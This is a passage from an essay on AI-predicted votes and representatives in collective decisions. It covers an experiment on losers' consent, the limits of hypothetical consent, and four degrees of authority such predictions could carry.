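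Someone also has to set the question. The mathematics covers all "on-topic" statements, but if the town asks where to build 500 homes, the organisers have to decide whether "build none" is on topic. Citizens' assemblies have the same problem. Revel and Pénigaud observe that the assemblies' organisers select the experts and set the priorities, and that the assemblies have struggled to redefine the questions they receive. Votes on the answers cannot make up for a question that leaves out what people care about most, so letting participants propose questions too would help.

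Finally, the check involves only the participants. If 100 people out of 20,000 approve a slate, the other 19,900 have not authorised it, even if the 100 are a perfect sample. A random sample is good evidence of what the town would say, but the consent of everyone outside it is still hypothetical. An elected council or a referendum would have to authorise the slate.

### Whether losers accept the result

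Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as fair "losers' consent". Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested whether AI could increase it. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, balanced among liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and giving strong priority to domestic applicants.

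The researchers randomly assigned about half the participants to first have a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and their views on work. They separately assigned about half of all participants to see an interactive map of the people interviewed, so participants had the interview, the map, both or neither. The map showed how strongly GPT-4.1 predicted, from each interview, that the person would support the proposal. Users had to explore the profiles of three people with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear them describe their experiences in their own voices.

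Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against them. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much the map changed the answers of people who had not done the interview. An effect of 0.7 would move someone from the middle of the group to above about three-quarters of it.

| Outcome | Effect of the map | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | 0.47 to 1.07 |
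| Trust in the outcome | 0.71 | 0.41 to 1.01 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.04 to 0.64 |
| Feeling that their input mattered | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.54 |

The first two effects are large. The other two are smaller and narrowly miss statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. Participants did not meaningfully change their views on the proposals, so the map seems to have made them more willing to accept losing without persuading them that they were wrong.

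The interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, but had little effect on most other outcomes. The interview also weakened the effect of the map. Among people who had done the interview, the map raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had invested more in the process and so reacted more negatively to losing. If that is right, people on the losing side may be harder to win over when a system asks them for a lot of information, as accurate AI representatives probably must.

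The researchers also interviewed 22 of the participants. One who had not seen the map called the process a "black box" and suspected that it was rigged. Another trusted it when they liked the result and questioned it otherwise. A third had seen the map but complained that majority support was not a reason to adopt a policy, since it did not show whether the policy was good for business. Participants wanted to see the votes and the arguments, and some wanted a chance to revise the proposals. They were generally happy for AI to collect and summarise opinions but did not want it to make the final decision, especially when the stakes were high.

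The experiment compared a decision shown with a detailed display to the same decision shown with almost no explanation, so it does not show that people accept AI-assisted decisions more readily than ordinary ones. A council might gain as much acceptance by publishing recordings of residents who disagree. The participants also had nothing at stake, and people who say they would abide by a $30 minimum wage might behave differently if they had to pay it.

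The researchers fixed the experiment's results to study how people react to losing. They chose which profiles each participant saw so that average predicted support matched the outcome. Participants who favoured the higher minimum wage saw mostly people who opposed it, and opponents saw mostly people who supported it. The opinions shown were real, but the decision did not come from counting them. Participants still trusted the decision much more after seeing the map.

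This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it shows that people can accept a decision without having given anyone the right to make it. A government could use a similar display to build trust in a result it had chosen in advance. Satisfaction surveys would not detect this, but an independent audit of who appeared on the map might. Acceptance cannot replace authorisation, though it still matters because decisions that losers reject are hard to enforce.

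*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a reluctance to join AI-facilitated deliberations. We cannot infer from this whether people would accept the result, since someone may refuse to attend a meeting and still respect its decision. A more useful experiment would give people the same unwelcome decision and tell different groups that it came from a vote, a council, or predicted votes. It could also vary whether people had a right of appeal.

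### Four degrees of authority

Much of the disagreement depends on what happens after the model produces its output. Organisers could give a prediction four different degrees of authority.

| Use | Who decides | What people can do about a bad prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | An elected body, which may ignore the prediction | Vote the body out |
| Subject to ratification | Voters or an elected body, after seeing the proposal | Reject the proposal |
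| Revocable delegation | Each person's AI representative, unless she overrides it | Override the vote or dismiss the representative |
| Binding | Nobody, since the output takes effect by itself | Use whatever appeal the law provides |

**Advisory use** needs no new authorisation, because an elected council already has the right to decide and can consult whomever it likes. The main risk is that the council will treat the advice as binding only when that suits it. Councillors could guard against this by publishing the prediction before they decide and giving their own reasons whether or not they follow it. The council in the example would then have had to explain why it preferred the hall, and supporters of the pool could have objected in time.

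**Ratification** replaces hypothetical consent with a real vote, but winning that vote shows only that people prefer the proposal to the alternative on offer. Suppose the pool opens for 10 hours a week and most residents want 30. If they judge options by their distance from 30, they will approve a proposal for 48 hours, because 48 is 18 hours away and the current 10 is 20 hours away. Whoever controls the system could therefore get 48 hours ratified, even though any figure from 13 to 47 would suit most residents better. Letting voters choose among several proposals, or amend the one they get, would reduce this power.

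Fulay and colleagues envision shareholder voting as **revocable delegation**, in which investors are notified of each vote and can correct their representative. If an investor knowingly appointed the representative, her consent is real, even if she later regrets a vote. She cannot fairly complain that nobody asked her, just as the owner of the painting could not have complained if he had signed a contract.

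If the notice arrives after the vote, she can correct the representative for next time but cannot change the result. A week's notice would let her override the representative's vote, but with hundreds of resolutions a year she would probably not read every message. The representative could refer a resolution to her for instructions only when its prediction was uncertain or the stakes were unusually high. She would also need to know that its stated reasons matched how it would vote in similar cases, which someone could test by giving it slightly different resolutions.

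Funds and governments that want broad coverage will also be tempted to skip the appointment. Few investors joined Vanguard's pilot, and enrolling everyone who did not object would reach more people. Some would be content with that, but others would never open the letter notifying them. Their enrollment would rest on hypothetical consent, even if leaving were easy.

**Binding use** is the hardest to defend, but a legislature could authorise it by passing a law that gave predicted votes legal effect, much as the Act for the 2011 referendum did for real ones. Legislatures already let unelected bodies such as central banks make binding decisions. But central bankers have to explain their decisions, and legislators can replace them or change the law. A system of predicted votes would need people with similar duties, and a way for residents to challenge a result and force a real vote.

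Revel and Pénigaud accept that elections are only one form of authorisation, but insist that authorisation must be conditional. They worry that if people came to see a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to overrule it, and the authorisation would become unconditional in practice. A legal power to switch the system off would then be of little use.

Binding predictions make most sense when people cannot be consulted, as with Dworkin's unconscious patient. There is no time to consult anyone when a self-driving car is about to crash, so its designers have to decide in advance how it will respond. Predicted public preferences may be a better basis for that decision than the designers' own opinions, but the manufacturer and the regulator would still have to answer for the rule they chose. The case for a binding prediction is weaker for the council with the pool and the sports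 hall, because it had time to hold a vote.
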